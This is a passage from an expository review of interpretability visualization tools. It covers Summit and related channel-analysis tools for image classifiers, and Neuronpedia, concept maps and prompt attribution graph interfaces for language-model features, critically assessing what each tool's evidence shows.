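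PageRank takes about 30 seconds per class, or more than eight hours for 1,000 classes run one after another. Hohman and colleagues processed all the classes in under 24 hours on a workstation with eight GPUs, 80 processor cores and 504 gigabytes of memory. Processing a single class takes a few minutes on one GPU. Users don't need such hardware, because the finished graphs open in a web browser.

### The interface

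Summit has three linked views. The *Embedding View* is a UMAP map with one dot per class, based on the image counts in one layer. Two classes are close together if their images tend to activate the same channels. A small diagram of the network sits above the map, and clicking another layer moves the dots to their positions for that layer. Each layer's UMAP run starts from the previous layer's result, which makes the moving dots easier to follow.

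The *Class Sidebar* lists the classes in order of their similarity to the selected one, which Summit computes from the counts rather than the projection. Each entry also shows the network's accuracy on the class and a small histogram of its predicted probabilities. A developer can sort by accuracy and start with the classes the network handles worst.

Selecting a class opens the *Attribution Graph View*, where each layer is a row and the layer nearest the output is at the top. Each channel appears as a synthetic feature visualization, drawn larger when more of the class's images strongly activate the channel. Thicker links have higher influence counts. When the user points at a channel, Summit highlights its links and shows the ten image patches from the dataset that most activate the channel, because a feature visualization alone can be hard to interpret. A slider hides the less important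 channels.

A graph's shape can be informative before the user inspects any channel. In layer mixed5a, the strawberry class has only a few large channels, while the drum class has many small ones. Hohman and colleagues take this to mean that the layer already has specific detectors for strawberries but has to combine several detectors to represent a drum.

### What the authors found

Summit's best-known example is the tench, a yellow-brown fish that InceptionV1 classifies accurately. The early layers of the tench graph contain no fish or water detectors but many channels that respond to fingers, hands and people. Fish and scale detectors first appear in a middle layer, and even these respond to the body of the fish, not to its eyes, face or fins. Because many of the image patches showed fingers holding a fish, the researchers looked at the training photographs and found that most show a person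 holding a tench. They concluded that the network represents tench by combining detectors for people with detectors for brown fish bodies and scales.

They then chose a fish that people do not usually hold, the lionfish, which has venomous spines. As they expected, its graph contained no people detectors. It also had few detectors for fish parts. Most channels responded to textures such as stripes and quills, until a channel for orange fish in water appeared in the final layers.

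The Embedding View also showed that the class "horsecart" changes neighbors from layer to layer. It is near machines such as harvesters and snowplows in the early layers, moves close to bison, wild boar and oxen in the middle layers, and returns to the machines in the final layers. Its graph contains channels for people, spoked wheels, horses' hips and, in later layers, horses with saddles and gear.

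The graphs for black bears and brown bears share many channels in the earlier layers but diverge nearer the output, where separate channels respond to black and brown fur and faces. Hohman and colleagues infer that the network distinguishes the two by colour, much as a person might.

The researchers also found five channels that responded strongly regardless of what the image showed. One of them, channel 67 in layer mixed3a, responds to the frame of the image. Because these channels appeared important for many unrelated classes, the researchers recomputed all the graphs without them.

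The researchers checked these findings to very different degrees. They confirmed the pattern of the five channels by hand in more than 100 classes and by computer in all of them. For the tench, they compared the graph with the training photographs. The lionfish comparison was a modest test of the same idea, since people detectors could have appeared in that graph too. The horsecart and bear findings rest on Summit's own displays. The researchers did not try recolouring photographs of brown bears, which would have tested the claim about colour.

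None of these checks tested whether changing the network or its input would change the prediction. The researchers removed the five supposedly irrelevant channels only from the graphs, not from the network. Hohman and colleagues also propose a new design that would make early predictions for classes such as zebra, which have a few prominent channels in the middle layers, but they report no trial of it.

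### Strong activation and causal importance

The main objection to Summit is that a channel can be very active without affecting the prediction. Summit's calculation uses the class only to select images. It stops at layer mixed5b and does not use the weights that turn that layer's activations into class scores. Scrambling those weights would make the network's predictions useless but leave every class attribution graph unchanged. A prominent channel in the tench graph could therefore have no effect on the tench score, or even lower it.

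Channels that detect people will activate on photographs of people, whatever the label. Most tench photographs contain people, so these channels could appear in the tench graph whether or not the network uses them to recognise the fish.

The links only partly account for the network's weights. Suppose channel A adds 6 to a later channel at some position, and channel B subtracts 6 at the same position. The two contributions cancel, yet Summit can record A as a strong influence and omit B, because it selects only high positive values. It also records five links for every later channel, even one that is barely active on the image.

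Hohman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree on how best to compute attribution, and suggest that Summit could start from relevance scores instead of activations. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* estimates how much an activation vector adds to each class's score. Summit's method of counting over images would also work with such a measure.

Another difficulty is that the researchers chose the cut-offs of 3 percent, five links and 7.5 percent, based largely on how activations, influences and PageRank scores were distributed. They report few differences in their tests as the number of images grew. Adding images makes the counts more stable but does not test the effect of a different threshold. In the toy layer above, changing the threshold by one percentage point removes the second channel, however many similar images there are.

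The thresholds matter most when a conclusion depends on something being absent from the graph. The lionfish graph has few channels that detect fish parts, but such channels could be active in every lionfish photograph and still fall just below the threshold. A user should lower the threshold before concluding that the network lacks these channels or does not use them.

### Testing the tench finding

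Two later papers suggest that human features raise the tench score in at least some classifiers, which Summit's graph could not establish. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) introduced a method that makes limited changes to a photograph to raise a classifier's confidence in a chosen class. When the target was "tench", human fingers and even faces appeared in some of the images. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) found similar features with a method based on an image generator. This second method provides weaker evidence, since the generator may add hands simply because they are common in photographs of tench.

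*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) used new photographs from Google Images to test whether a classifier needs people in the picture to recognise a tench. The classifier recognised 40 out of 40 tench held by people and 39 out of 40 in a net, but it was less accurate for tench underwater. The groups are too small to rule out a difference of a few percentage points, but that classifier clearly did not need the people. Photographs without people may have looked difficult mainly because some of them show the fish underwater.

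If InceptionV1 behaves in the same way, the body of a fish out of water is often enough for it to recognise a tench, though people may add to the evidence. It would then be too strong to conclude that the network relies on people to recognise the class. Hohman and colleagues found detectors for both people and fish bodies, but their graph could not show how much each contributed.

Interventions can measure such contributions. Singla and Feizi (2021) added noise to the parts of a photograph that contain a suspected cue but not the object. For the class "band aid", adding noise to the fingers reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier from 2015, by 41.5 percentage points (27 more errors on 65 images). Adding noise to the hands in tench photographs would directly test Summit's finding.

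The reverse test uses photographs that contain the cue but not the object. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) assembled such photographs for 100 ImageNet classes, and several classifiers consistently assigned them to the absent class. Tench is among the 100, so some classifiers can apparently predict "tench" when no fish is present. This test doesn't show whether a classifier needs the cue, because it may predict "tench" from the cue alone and still recognise the fish when the cue is removed.

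### What a demonstration can establish

The Summit paper reports demonstrations but no formal user study. Hohman and colleagues showed the program to machine-learning researchers at companies and government laboratories, and discussed plans for long-term studies in which the researchers would use it on their own models.

Such demonstrations show that the program works on a real network with a large dataset, and that someone who knows the program well can use it to form a specific and surprising hypothesis. The tench example does this convincingly. Summit is also public, so other people can open the same graphs and disagree with the paper's descriptions of the channels.

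Summit's examples do not show how often exploration succeeds. The authors discuss a few of the 1,000 classes and chose the examples themselves. Readers cannot tell how many graphs the authors opened without learning anything, or how many plausible interpretations turned out to be wrong. A new user might also misread displays that the designers find obvious.

The authors also did not compare Summit with a simpler method. Anyone who opened the folder of tench photographs would notice the anglers within seconds and could suspect that the network might depend on people, though they would not learn which channels respond to them. To improve on this, Summit would have to lead users to the right folder among 1,000 or show something that the photographs do not. The horsecart example might do the latter, since photographs cannot show how a class moves between layers, but it is one of the findings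 the authors did not test independently.

### Grouping similar channels: NeuroCartography

Summit draws every channel separately, although several may respond to nearly the same thing. InceptionV1, for example, has more than one detector for dog faces. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by grouping similar channels before drawing the graph. It measures importance and influence as Summit does, but averages the values over each group.

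Their program first finds the 200 images that activate each channel most. Two channels are candidates for the same group if their sets of images overlap enough. The overlap s is the number of shared images divided by the number of distinct images in the two sets, the same ratio the Embedding Comparator uses. Comparing every pair of channels would be slow, so the program uses *min-hashing*. It puts all the images in a random order and records which image from each channel's set comes first. The chance that two channels have the same first image equals s.

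The program repeats this with many random orders and arranges the results in b bands of r each. Two channels become candidates if they match throughout at least one band, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

With the values Park and colleagues chose, r = 3 and b = 2,000, this first step lets through many pairs of channels with little overlap. Two channels that share 36 of their 200 top images have an overlap of about 0.1 but an 86 percent chance of becoming candidates.

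Cars and roads often appear together, so a car detector and a road detector could pass the first step together. The second step therefore compares where in the image the channels are active. It uses the same shortcut on up to 100 sampled images, with r = 15 and b = 20. This makes it much stricter for any one image: active areas with an overlap of 0.9 match 99 percent of the time, and those with an overlap of 0.5 almost never do. But two channels are put in the same group if they match on a single image, so they may behave differently on the others.

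NeuroCartography also maps all the channels, placing those that often respond to the same images close together. In its *concept cascade*, the user selects a group of channels, and the program sets their activations to 1 everywhere and passes them through the later layers without any image. The researchers used this to trace a general dog-face group to more specific channels for furry dog faces. The cascade tests whether the connections can carry such a signal, although no photograph would activate one group everywhere and nothing else.

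Unlike Hohman and colleagues, Park and colleagues tested part of their system on outsiders. They recruited 244 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected 3,374 judgements. Each task showed image patches for six channels. Some sets contained five channels from one group and one from elsewhere in the network, while others were random. The workers selected the patches that belonged together, if any did, and described what those patches had in common.

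Workers wrongly included the intruder 11.8 percent of the time when NeuroCartography formed the group, and 6.1 percent when the researchers picked it by hand. The corresponding error rate for the random sets was 30.6 percent, so people often saw a common theme where there was none. When the researchers ranked channels by the share of workers who included them, a true member ranked above an intruder with a probability of about 0.91 for the automatic groups and 0.97 for the hand-picked ones. Different workers' descriptions of the same group were also more alike than descriptions of different groups.

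The study shows that people who did not build the program can recognise most of its groups, which Summit's demonstrations did not establish. This outcome was likely, however, because the program groups channels that respond to the same images in the same places, and the workers then see patches that strongly activate those channels. The workers never used the interface, so the study does not measure whether the interface leads users to correct conclusions about the network. The study also does not show that the grouped channels do the same job. Park and colleagues suggest testing for redundancy by removing channels and tracking accuracy.

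Recognising what a channel responds to does not show how it affects a model's predictions. Summit's developers, for example, noticed a few channels far from all the rest on their map and found that these responded to watermarks. They reasoned that watermarks can appear on any kind of photograph, so these channels rarely respond together with detectors for particular content. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) later found that adding a transparent watermark to ImageNet's validation images reduced accuracy by 10.7 percent on average across models, with ResNet-50 falling from 76.1 to 49.4 percent. The models had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of the class "carton". Channels that look isolated on a map of which channels respond together may therefore still strongly affect the output.

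Grouping also cannot separate the unrelated things that a single channel responds to. For example, one InceptionV1 channel responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and NeuroCartography can only assign the whole channel to a group.

### Comparing channels across classes: ChannelExplorer

Summit's five irrelevant channels looked important because they were active for every class. Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025) described *ChannelExplorer*, a tool that ranks channels by how differently they respond to different classes. It shows the network as a diagram in which each layer opens to its own views, but it does not draw a graph of influential channels. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues state in a 2026 revision of the paper that they measure how selectively channels respond to classes, not the channels' causal effects on later layers.

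The user chooses some classes and a few images from each. For every layer, a scatterplot shows which images have similar activations. A grid of coloured cells shows how much the most active channels overlap for each pair of images. A heatmap has a row for each channel and a column for each image, with the images grouped by class. A channel that responds to all the tiger sharks and nothing else produces a dark stripe across the tiger-shark columns. The program sorts the rows by the distances between classes, so channels that respond equally to everything appear at the bottom.

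The scatterplot has the weaknesses of other projections. The 2026 version uses t-SNE by default, partly because earlier tools did. Its paper also presents the plots as evidence that t-SNE and UMAP preserve the distances between classes better than PCA does, though benchmarks generally find the reverse. However, the program also marks clusters that it computes from the original activations, and the grid of overlaps does not depend on a projection.

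In one demonstration, the scatterplot for 50 images of the class "tiger cat" split into two clusters in the later layers. One cluster consisted of tigers, which are a separate class in ImageNet. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* had already reported tigers in the training images for this class. Finding label errors is a good use for such a tool, because the user can check the answer by looking at the photographs, without understanding the network.

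Another demonstration tested the ranking of channels in the last convolutional block of InceptionV3, a successor to InceptionV1. The researchers removed up to 74 percent of the channels, starting from the bottom of the ranking. Mean average precision, a measure of how well the network ranks its predictions, was 0.498 on 50,000 validation images, compared with 0.500 before. This shows that the network could work nearly as well without those channels. It is less clear how much the result depends on the ranking, since the layer may have many more channels than it needs. Removing 74 percent at random would help test this.

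The researchers also ran one-hour sessions, each guided by one of the authors, with nine graduate students who had taken a deep learning course. The abstract calls the participants expert users, although three came from other fields. They worked with 25 images from five classes, including two of sharks and two of cats. All nine agreed that white sharks and tiger sharks were the most easily confused pair and that the African hunting dog was the clearest class. They split five to four on whether Persian cats or white sharks varied most within their class.

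In another task, the students traced a confusing image back from the output to find the layer where the confusion became less noticeable. They chose four different layers between them. The 2025 version says their responses "widely varied", whereas the 2026 version reports the same layers but says the students identified "a similar range of layers" and treats this as a sign of stable reasoning. Since the students worked backwards from the output, they were likely to settle on late layers anyway, and a range of four layers gives a developer only a rough idea of where to start retraining.

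In the last task, the students had to find channels that respond to the wrong things. They all picked channels from the bottom half of the heatmap, and removing those channels did not affect the network's performance. But the researchers had already removed the bottom 74 percent of a layer with almost no loss. Any selection from the bottom half would probably have given the same result, so the result is weak evidence of the students' judgement. The sessions show that people can learn to read the displays after an explanation, and that they agree on the more obvious patterns. The 2025 version acknowledges that the tool can only narrow a fault to a range of possible regions and cannot pinpoint the layer or channel.

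All three tools depend on channels whose maps correspond to places in an image. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues say this limits ChannelExplorer's use with transformers, the type of network used in current language models and many newer image models. Tools for language models work with features instead of channels, and their prompt attribution graphs trace one output at a time rather than summarising a whole class.

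## Browsers for language-model features and circuits

Tools for language models mostly show the passages in which a feature is active and the output words it makes more or less likely. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic established this format in *Towards Monosemanticity*, publishing an interactive page for every feature in 90 sparse autoencoders. They studied a tiny one-layer language model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

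They also published two other views. One listed every feature active on each token of 25 texts, so a reader could start from a passage and see which features respond to it. The other was a UMAP plot of 4,608 features from two of the SAEs. Most later browsers combine the same three views.

### What a feature page contains

Neuronpedia has a page for a feature in layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Two language models wrote explanations for it. One explanation is "lens", and the other mentions technical terms for camera equipment, above all "lens". The feature's *density*, the share of tokens on which it is active, is 0.004 percent. Feature pages usually show the density beside a histogram of the feature's activations and a list of top-activating examples.

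The page also lists the output words that the feature most promotes and suppresses. To find them, the program takes the feature's direction d and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which the model uses to turn its last activation vector into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary:

s = W_U d

The feature promotes the tokens with the highest entries in s. For the lens feature, the top four are forms of "lens" and "lenses", with scores from 0.09 to 0.12. The rest, such as "Sense" and "lush", score 0.07. The match between the top four tokens and the explanation is good evidence for the explanation because the calculation uses only the model's weights and the feature's direction, not example passages.

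The two sources of evidence sometimes conflict. Neuronpedia's explanation for one feature in Pythia-70M, a small research model, is about "pieces" or components of things. But the token that the feature promotes most is an opening quotation mark, and the tokens it suppresses most are closing brackets and quotation marks joined to other punctuation. The explanation may be wrong, or the list of output tokens may be misleading because the feature is in the third of the model's six layers and the formula leaves out the effects of later layers.

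The list can also mislead because a unit's main effect may come several words later. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured which neurons contributed most to each output word in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. More than half the time, the top first-layer neuron was at an earlier token than the one from which the model predicted the word.

Examples from a feature's whole activation range show whether an explanation fits weak activations as well as strong ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. For each feature, they showed some of the 20 passages that activated it most strongly and linked to a larger random sample. For four features with simple interpretations, they had Claude 3 Opus grade how well about 1,000 activations per feature matched the proposed description. Strong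 activations consistently matched it, and weaker ones matched it less well. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transport infrastructure responded weakly to instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

Templeton and colleagues found it easier to check whether the passages that activate a feature fit its description than to measure how reliably the feature activates on text that fits. A list of activating passages isn't enough to measure this reliability, because it leaves out passages where the feature should have been active but wasn't. Many feature pages therefore have a box where users can test their own sentences.

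Explanations also depend on the information given to the language model that usually writes them. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a feature that an older method labelled "citation numbers". In the feature's top examples, the token after the most strongly activating one was always "8". A new method, which also gives the language model a list of the tokens that come next, labelled the feature "say 8". Lin, who created Neuronpedia, warns that the new method may do worse on subtle patterns that extend over long passages, although his team had not found an example.

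### Neuronpedia in late 2026

Neuronpedia began in 2023 and became open source in March 2025. By November 2026, users could search more than 50 million of its features and other vectors. Its models range from GPT-2 Small, released in 2019, to recent open models such as Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Users can search by typing a description, which returns features with similar explanations, or by entering a text, which the site runs through the model to find the features most active on it. Searching by description misses any feature with a poor explanation. Searching by text doesn't depend on explanations, but it can return many results. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, up to 300 features were active on an average token, so a 20-token sentence could produce up to 6,000 activations.

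On the steering page, users can steer several features at once and fix the random seed, so that chance differences in word choice do not look like effects of steering. Each feature page has its own address, and users can collect pages into lists, leave comments and request new explanations. Researchers can also do all of this from their own programs.

Neuronpedia now covers more than SAE features. According to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, the site added a browser for more than 36,000 attention heads in June 2026 and pages for 8.6 million ordinary neurons in November. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. In May the site added *natural language autoencoders*, which translate a model's activations into text. It also hosts material from AxBench, a project by Stanford researchers who found that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering.

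Published findings can become hard to check when a feature browser shuts down. In 2024 Goodfire released an interface for exploring and steering Llama 3, but the company's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* now carries a February 2026 notice that the interface is deprecated. Neuronpedia's open code reduces this risk, since other people can run a copy.

### Starting from a concept: ConceptViz

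ConceptViz helps users choose which words to search for and which layer to look in, because a search box is most useful to people who already know both. It uses the explanations of Gemma-2-2b's features stored on Neuronpedia.

An OpenAI text encoder turns the user's query and each feature's explanation into vectors with 3,072 entries. The program ranks all the features by how similar their explanations are to the query and counts how many of the top 10, top 100 and top 1,000 come from each layer. It then ranks the layers on each count and averages the three ranks, and the layer with the lowest average comes first. Using three cut-offs prevents a few excellent matches, or many vague ones, from deciding the result.

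This ranking measures how many explanations in a layer resemble the query. A layer that represents the concept well could still rank low if the language model that wrote the explanations described the layer's features badly.

The user picks a layer and sees a UMAP map of the explanations of its features, with a red pin marking the query. The map divides into 10, 30 or 90 labelled clusters as the user zooms in. Clicking on a feature opens its page, which includes an unusual plot for checking the explanation. The program ranks a sample of passages by the feature's highest activation in each and by each passage's similarity to the explanation, then plots one rank against the other. If the explanation is good, the points lie near the diagonal. High activation with low similarity suggests that the feature responds to something the explanation leaves out, while high similarity with low activation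 suggests that the explanation is too broad.

Li and colleagues demonstrate the system with the query "plant". GPT-4o suggested a longer version that mentioned cultivation and agriculture, and the user accepted it because it matched more explanations. The early layers ranked highest, and the user chose layer 4. On the map, feature 983 was near a cluster about the environment. Its explanation was "references to plants and plant-related topics", and its associated words were forms of "plant", such as "plants" and "planted".

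One passage in the plot had high activation but low similarity to the explanation. The user opened it and found "plant" used to mean a factory. The user concluded that the feature mainly detects the word itself, while associating it with the botanical meaning. The plot helped the user find this passage, which an ordinary list of top-activating examples might have buried among dozens about gardening.

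The user then tested the interpretation with sentences containing "plant", which activated the feature as expected. The user also steered the model as it continued a sentence about walking into the most beautiful garden in the world. Raising the feature's activation put more plants and botanical words in the text, and lowering it shifted the focus towards the surroundings and the visitor's emotions.

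These tests support part of the conclusion. The typed sentences contained the word "plant", so they cannot show whether the meaning alone activates the feature. Sentences about ferns and oaks that avoid the word would test that. The steering result suggests a botanical effect, but the garden prompt already made plants a likely subject. A prompt about a car factory would have been a harder test. Ideally, a second run would have steered by the same amount along an unrelated direction, to show how much any change of that size disturbs the text.

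In another demonstration, the user started from a superhero feature and asked which other features were active on names such as Superman and Batman. The program found three. One turned out to respond to heroes from entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter, but not to mythological heroes such as Hercules. The user regarded the three with suspicion at first, because the map placed them in clusters labelled technical, medical and scientific. (Li and colleagues also ran a study with 12 students.)

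### Starting from an overview: Concept Explorer

Users who search by query find only what they think to ask for. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, describe Concept Explorer, which lets users start with an overview of all the features and then move to finer detail. They tried it on 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small language model. GPT-5 mini wrote an explanation of each feature from its 16 top-activating examples, and a text encoder turned the explanations into vectors.

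The program builds a hierarchy from these vectors with a method called HUMAP:

1. It links each explanation to its nearest neighbours, with link strengths computed as in UMAP.
2. It simulates random walks along the links. The explanations that the walks visit most often become *landmarks*, which make up the next level.
3. It measures how similar two landmarks are by the overlap between their neighbourhoods, and uses UMAP to draw the landmarks on a map.
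4. It repeats the process to build smaller and more general levels.

Each landmark has a region of influence, made up of the features it represents on the level below. Clicking a landmark redraws that region as a separate map. In one example, a landmark for markers and symbols had 20 features in its region. The new map separated programming tokens, placeholder markers and Java annotations, and list separators. Another region contained features for punctuation, including one specific to dashes and list markers.

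The tool also looks for rare concepts. Its candidates are features that are far from any dense group on the map or have a small region of influence. Both criteria measure whether a feature's description is unusual rather than how often the feature is active. A feature with an unusual description might be active on one token in ten. The density on its Neuronpedia page would show this frequency directly. Distance on the map is also a weak guide because projections can misplace outliers.

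Some of the structure may come from how GPT-5 mini received the examples. The prompt marked each activating token with double angle brackets, and several explanations describe these brackets as part of the original text. One mentions emojis and arrows "placed in" the brackets to mark categories. The placeholder markers that Marcílio-Jr and Eler report as a finding include an empty pair of double angle brackets, so part of that group could be an artefact of the prompt, though the data may also contain genuine examples. Checking the original passages without the added brackets would settle the question.

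Marcílio-Jr and Eler illustrate the tool with their own exploration and report no user study. Their examples show that the hierarchy can group features with related descriptions, but not whether users find more with it than by searching.

### Showing only chosen concepts

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, doubt that a map of every feature is useful, because many features are of low quality or respond to several unrelated things. Their tool starts from a list of concepts and hides features unrelated to them. One list has 1,448 everyday concepts, such as "panda" and "breadsticks", in 53 categories, and the other has 1,683 concepts from eight academic disciplines. The researchers used sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b with about 65,000 features in each of 26 layers, a total of 1.7 million. By default,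 the tool keeps a feature if the similarity between its explanation and a concept is above 0.5.

It shows the chosen features in a UMAP map and a *ball mapper* graph. To build the graph, the program picks some features as centres and draws a ball of radius ε around each, so that the balls together cover all the features. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a feature.

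Suppose five points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and ε is 1. A ball around 1 contains 0, 1 and 2, and a ball around 3 contains 2 and 3. Their nodes are linked because both balls contain 2. The point at 10 gets an unlinked node. The links depend on ε but not on where the program draws the nodes, so the drawing cannot create a false link. If ε were 0.5, all five points would be in separate, unlinked nodes. The tool estimates ε from the data, then shrinks the balls until none contains more than five features, though users can change both settings.

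In one case, two features about music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space but appeared apart on the UMAP map, while the graph put them in the same node. Another node, on the border between food and animals, contained features for sugar, honey and bees.

Yan and colleagues also compared layers. On the UMAP maps, features for everyday concepts were densely packed in early layers, split into two large clusters in the middle layers and came together again in later layers. The researchers suggest that the model forms broad representations, then specialised ones, and finally combines them. The ball mapper graph showed many smaller clusters in the middle layers, which complicates this account. Each layer's map also shows a different set of features, selected by their explanations, so a change in the map might reflect which explanations passed the threshold as well as a change in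 the model.

The method works best for questions about known concepts, such as how food and animals relate. It can't reveal a concept missing from the list, and it hides any relevant feature whose explanation is bad. Yan and colleagues consider the method's dependence on automatic explanations a key limitation.

### Similar descriptions and similar features

The maps in ConceptViz and Concept Explorer place two features close together if language models described them in similar words, even if the features have different directions in the network and respond to different tokens. The same feature can therefore appear in very different places depending on its explanation. The feature that Lin discusses would appear near features for academic references if its explanation were "citation numbers", and near features for digits if its explanation were "say 8".

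There was a similar conflict in the superhero demonstration, where three features were active on superhero names but the map put them in technical, medical and scientific clusters. The user read the top-activating examples for one of these features and found little in common among them, so caution was justified. But another was the entertainment feature, which was relevant, and a user who relied on the cluster labels alone would have dismissed it.

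Yan and colleagues use explanations to select features but place them using the features' own vectors, which can reveal relationships that the explanations don't show. A search for "fox" found features about Fox News in successive layers, and their nearest neighbour was a feature for wolves. A map based on explanations would probably have put these far apart, because descriptions of a television channel and a wild animal have little in common. Users of any such map can check it quickly against Neuronpedia's feature pages, which list other features with similar directions.

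Coherent feature descriptions are not strong evidence that a network has learned the concepts described. Aitchison (2025) reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights had explanation scores similar to those of SAEs trained on normal models. Features can pick up recurring words and topics that are already in the text. A map with clear clusters for law, cooking and football could therefore come from a model with random weights.

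Counting the points in a region can also mislead. Google's PAIR research group published a map of 16,384 Gemma Scope features, many of which concern programming. The group thinks this probably reflects the training data. That is plausible, but an SAE can also split one topic into many narrow features, so a region's large size may reflect the SAE more than how much the model relies on the topic.

### Interfaces for prompt attribution graphs

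A *prompt attribution graph* shows how features produce a particular output for a single prompt, whereas feature pages and maps only show features one by one or in groups. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a program that makes these graphs for open models, with an interface on Neuronpedia. By mid-June 2025, about two weeks later, users had generated almost 5,000 graphs, according to Lin.

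The graphs mostly use *transcoders*, which are closely related to SAEs. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP block, a small network that processes each token separately. An SAE reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder takes an MLP block's input and approximates the block's output as a sum of a few features. Each graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the features active at each token, the most likely output words, and the transcoders' approximation errors.

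Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, give the strength of the link between two features as

a = f J g

Here f is the vector that the earlier feature adds, and g is the vector with which the later feature reads its input. The matrix J describes how the model carries information from the earlier feature to the later one on this prompt. If the vectors have two entries and J is the identity matrix, then f = (2, 1) and g = (3, −1) give a link of 2×3 − 1×1 = 5, so the earlier feature helps activate the later one. With f = (1, 4) and the same g, the link is −1, so the earlier feature inhibits the later one.

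A standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model should complete with "Austin". A user would typically work through the graph as follows:

1. **Prune.** The program keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output until they account for a chosen share of the total. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, found that in Gemma-2-2b a share of 0.7 leaves about 585 features, while 0.4 leaves 40 to 80.
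2. **Pin.** The user clicks on nodes to see their links and feature pages, and pins the important ones to a smaller graph beside the full one.
3. **Group and label.** The user combines features with similar roles into a *supernode* and names it. For this prompt, the names might be "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin".
4. **Intervene.** The user suppresses or amplifies a supernode and checks whether the output changes as expected. If the model first works out the state, then suppressing "Texas" should make "Austin" less likely.

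Lin (2025) reports in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that Neuronpedia added the last step in August 2025. Users can also save their smaller graph and share it by URL, so colleagues can challenge both the grouping and the conclusion.

A prompt attribution graph covers one text, whereas Summit's graph covers a whole class, so a user who finds "Texas" in the Dallas graph can't tell from it how the model handles Chicago. But the program traces a prompt attribution graph back from the output and, unlike Summit, accounts for the model's final weights and records negative influences. Pruning removes nodes that are highly active but contribute nothing to the answer.

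Prompt attribution graphs are also incomplete. The transcoders only approximate the model. For a graph of how GPT-2 completes 'The opposite of "large" is', Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.77, which means, roughly, that 77 percent of the influence from prompt to output runs through features and the rest through unexplained errors. The standard method also treats the model's attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why the model attended to "Dallas". In April 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs that include attention.

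Graph size is also a practical problem, because similar features often appear in several layers and a graph can contain many copies of what a person would regard as one step. Draye and colleagues built software for *cross-layer transcoders*, which make the graphs more compact by letting one feature contribute to the output of several layers. In their interface, users can define groups, draw links between them and intervene on a whole group at once.

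### Letting language models label the graphs

Fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours, so annotating Neuronpedia's first 5,000 graphs would take at least 5,000 hours. Patel and colleagues automated the process with GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five activating passages and the output words the feature affects. It then proposes supernodes for the 50 most influential features, assigns the remaining features in batches, merges duplicates and drops irrelevant groups. A heavily pruned graph costs about 5 cents to annotate, and a dense one about 60 cents.

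They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read the description of a supernode and had to pick its member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 66.6 percent of the time for human-made groups and 81 to 83 percent for automatic groups of comparable size. In the other test, it had to pick the five passages out of ten that activated a feature in the group. The scores for human-made and automatic groups were almost identical, at about 82 percent.

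The first test favours the automatic method because GPT-5 mini formed its groups by comparing feature descriptions. A person might group features that have the same links in the graph but different descriptions, and such a group would score lower on this test. The test with passages is fairer, and it showed no clear difference. Neither test measures whether a group plays a single role in the model's computation.

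In a further experiment that came closer to that question, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. Their program found a supernode for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97. In two of the others, the feature was in the graph but the program failed to group it, and in one the feature was missing from the pruned graph. GPT-5 mini had access to the prompt and could presumably link Dallas to Texas, so a correctly named group is not enough evidence on its own. But suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely and doubling their activations made it more likely, which shows that the groups affect the output.

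Open-ended exploration was less productive. The researchers annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were. They read the top ten and found two worth presenting. In one, Gemma-2-2b completed a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the model was planning ahead. A simpler explanation is that "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so river features could help predict "Fork" without any plan for the words after it.

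Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its links. On arithmetic prompts, the method's labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier researchers had found.

ADAG, the system by Arora and colleagues, groups units by what they do in the graph instead of by their descriptions. It works directly on MLP neurons and needs no SAE or transcoder. For each neuron, it estimates how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output word. It then compares two neurons on each set of estimates and takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities u and v, 2uv/(u + v). Similarities of 0.8 and 0.4, for example, give 0.53. ADAG treats a negative similarity as zero, which makes the mean zero and helps separate neurons that promote a word from neurons that suppress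 it. A clustering method then forms the groups, though the researchers still choose how many.

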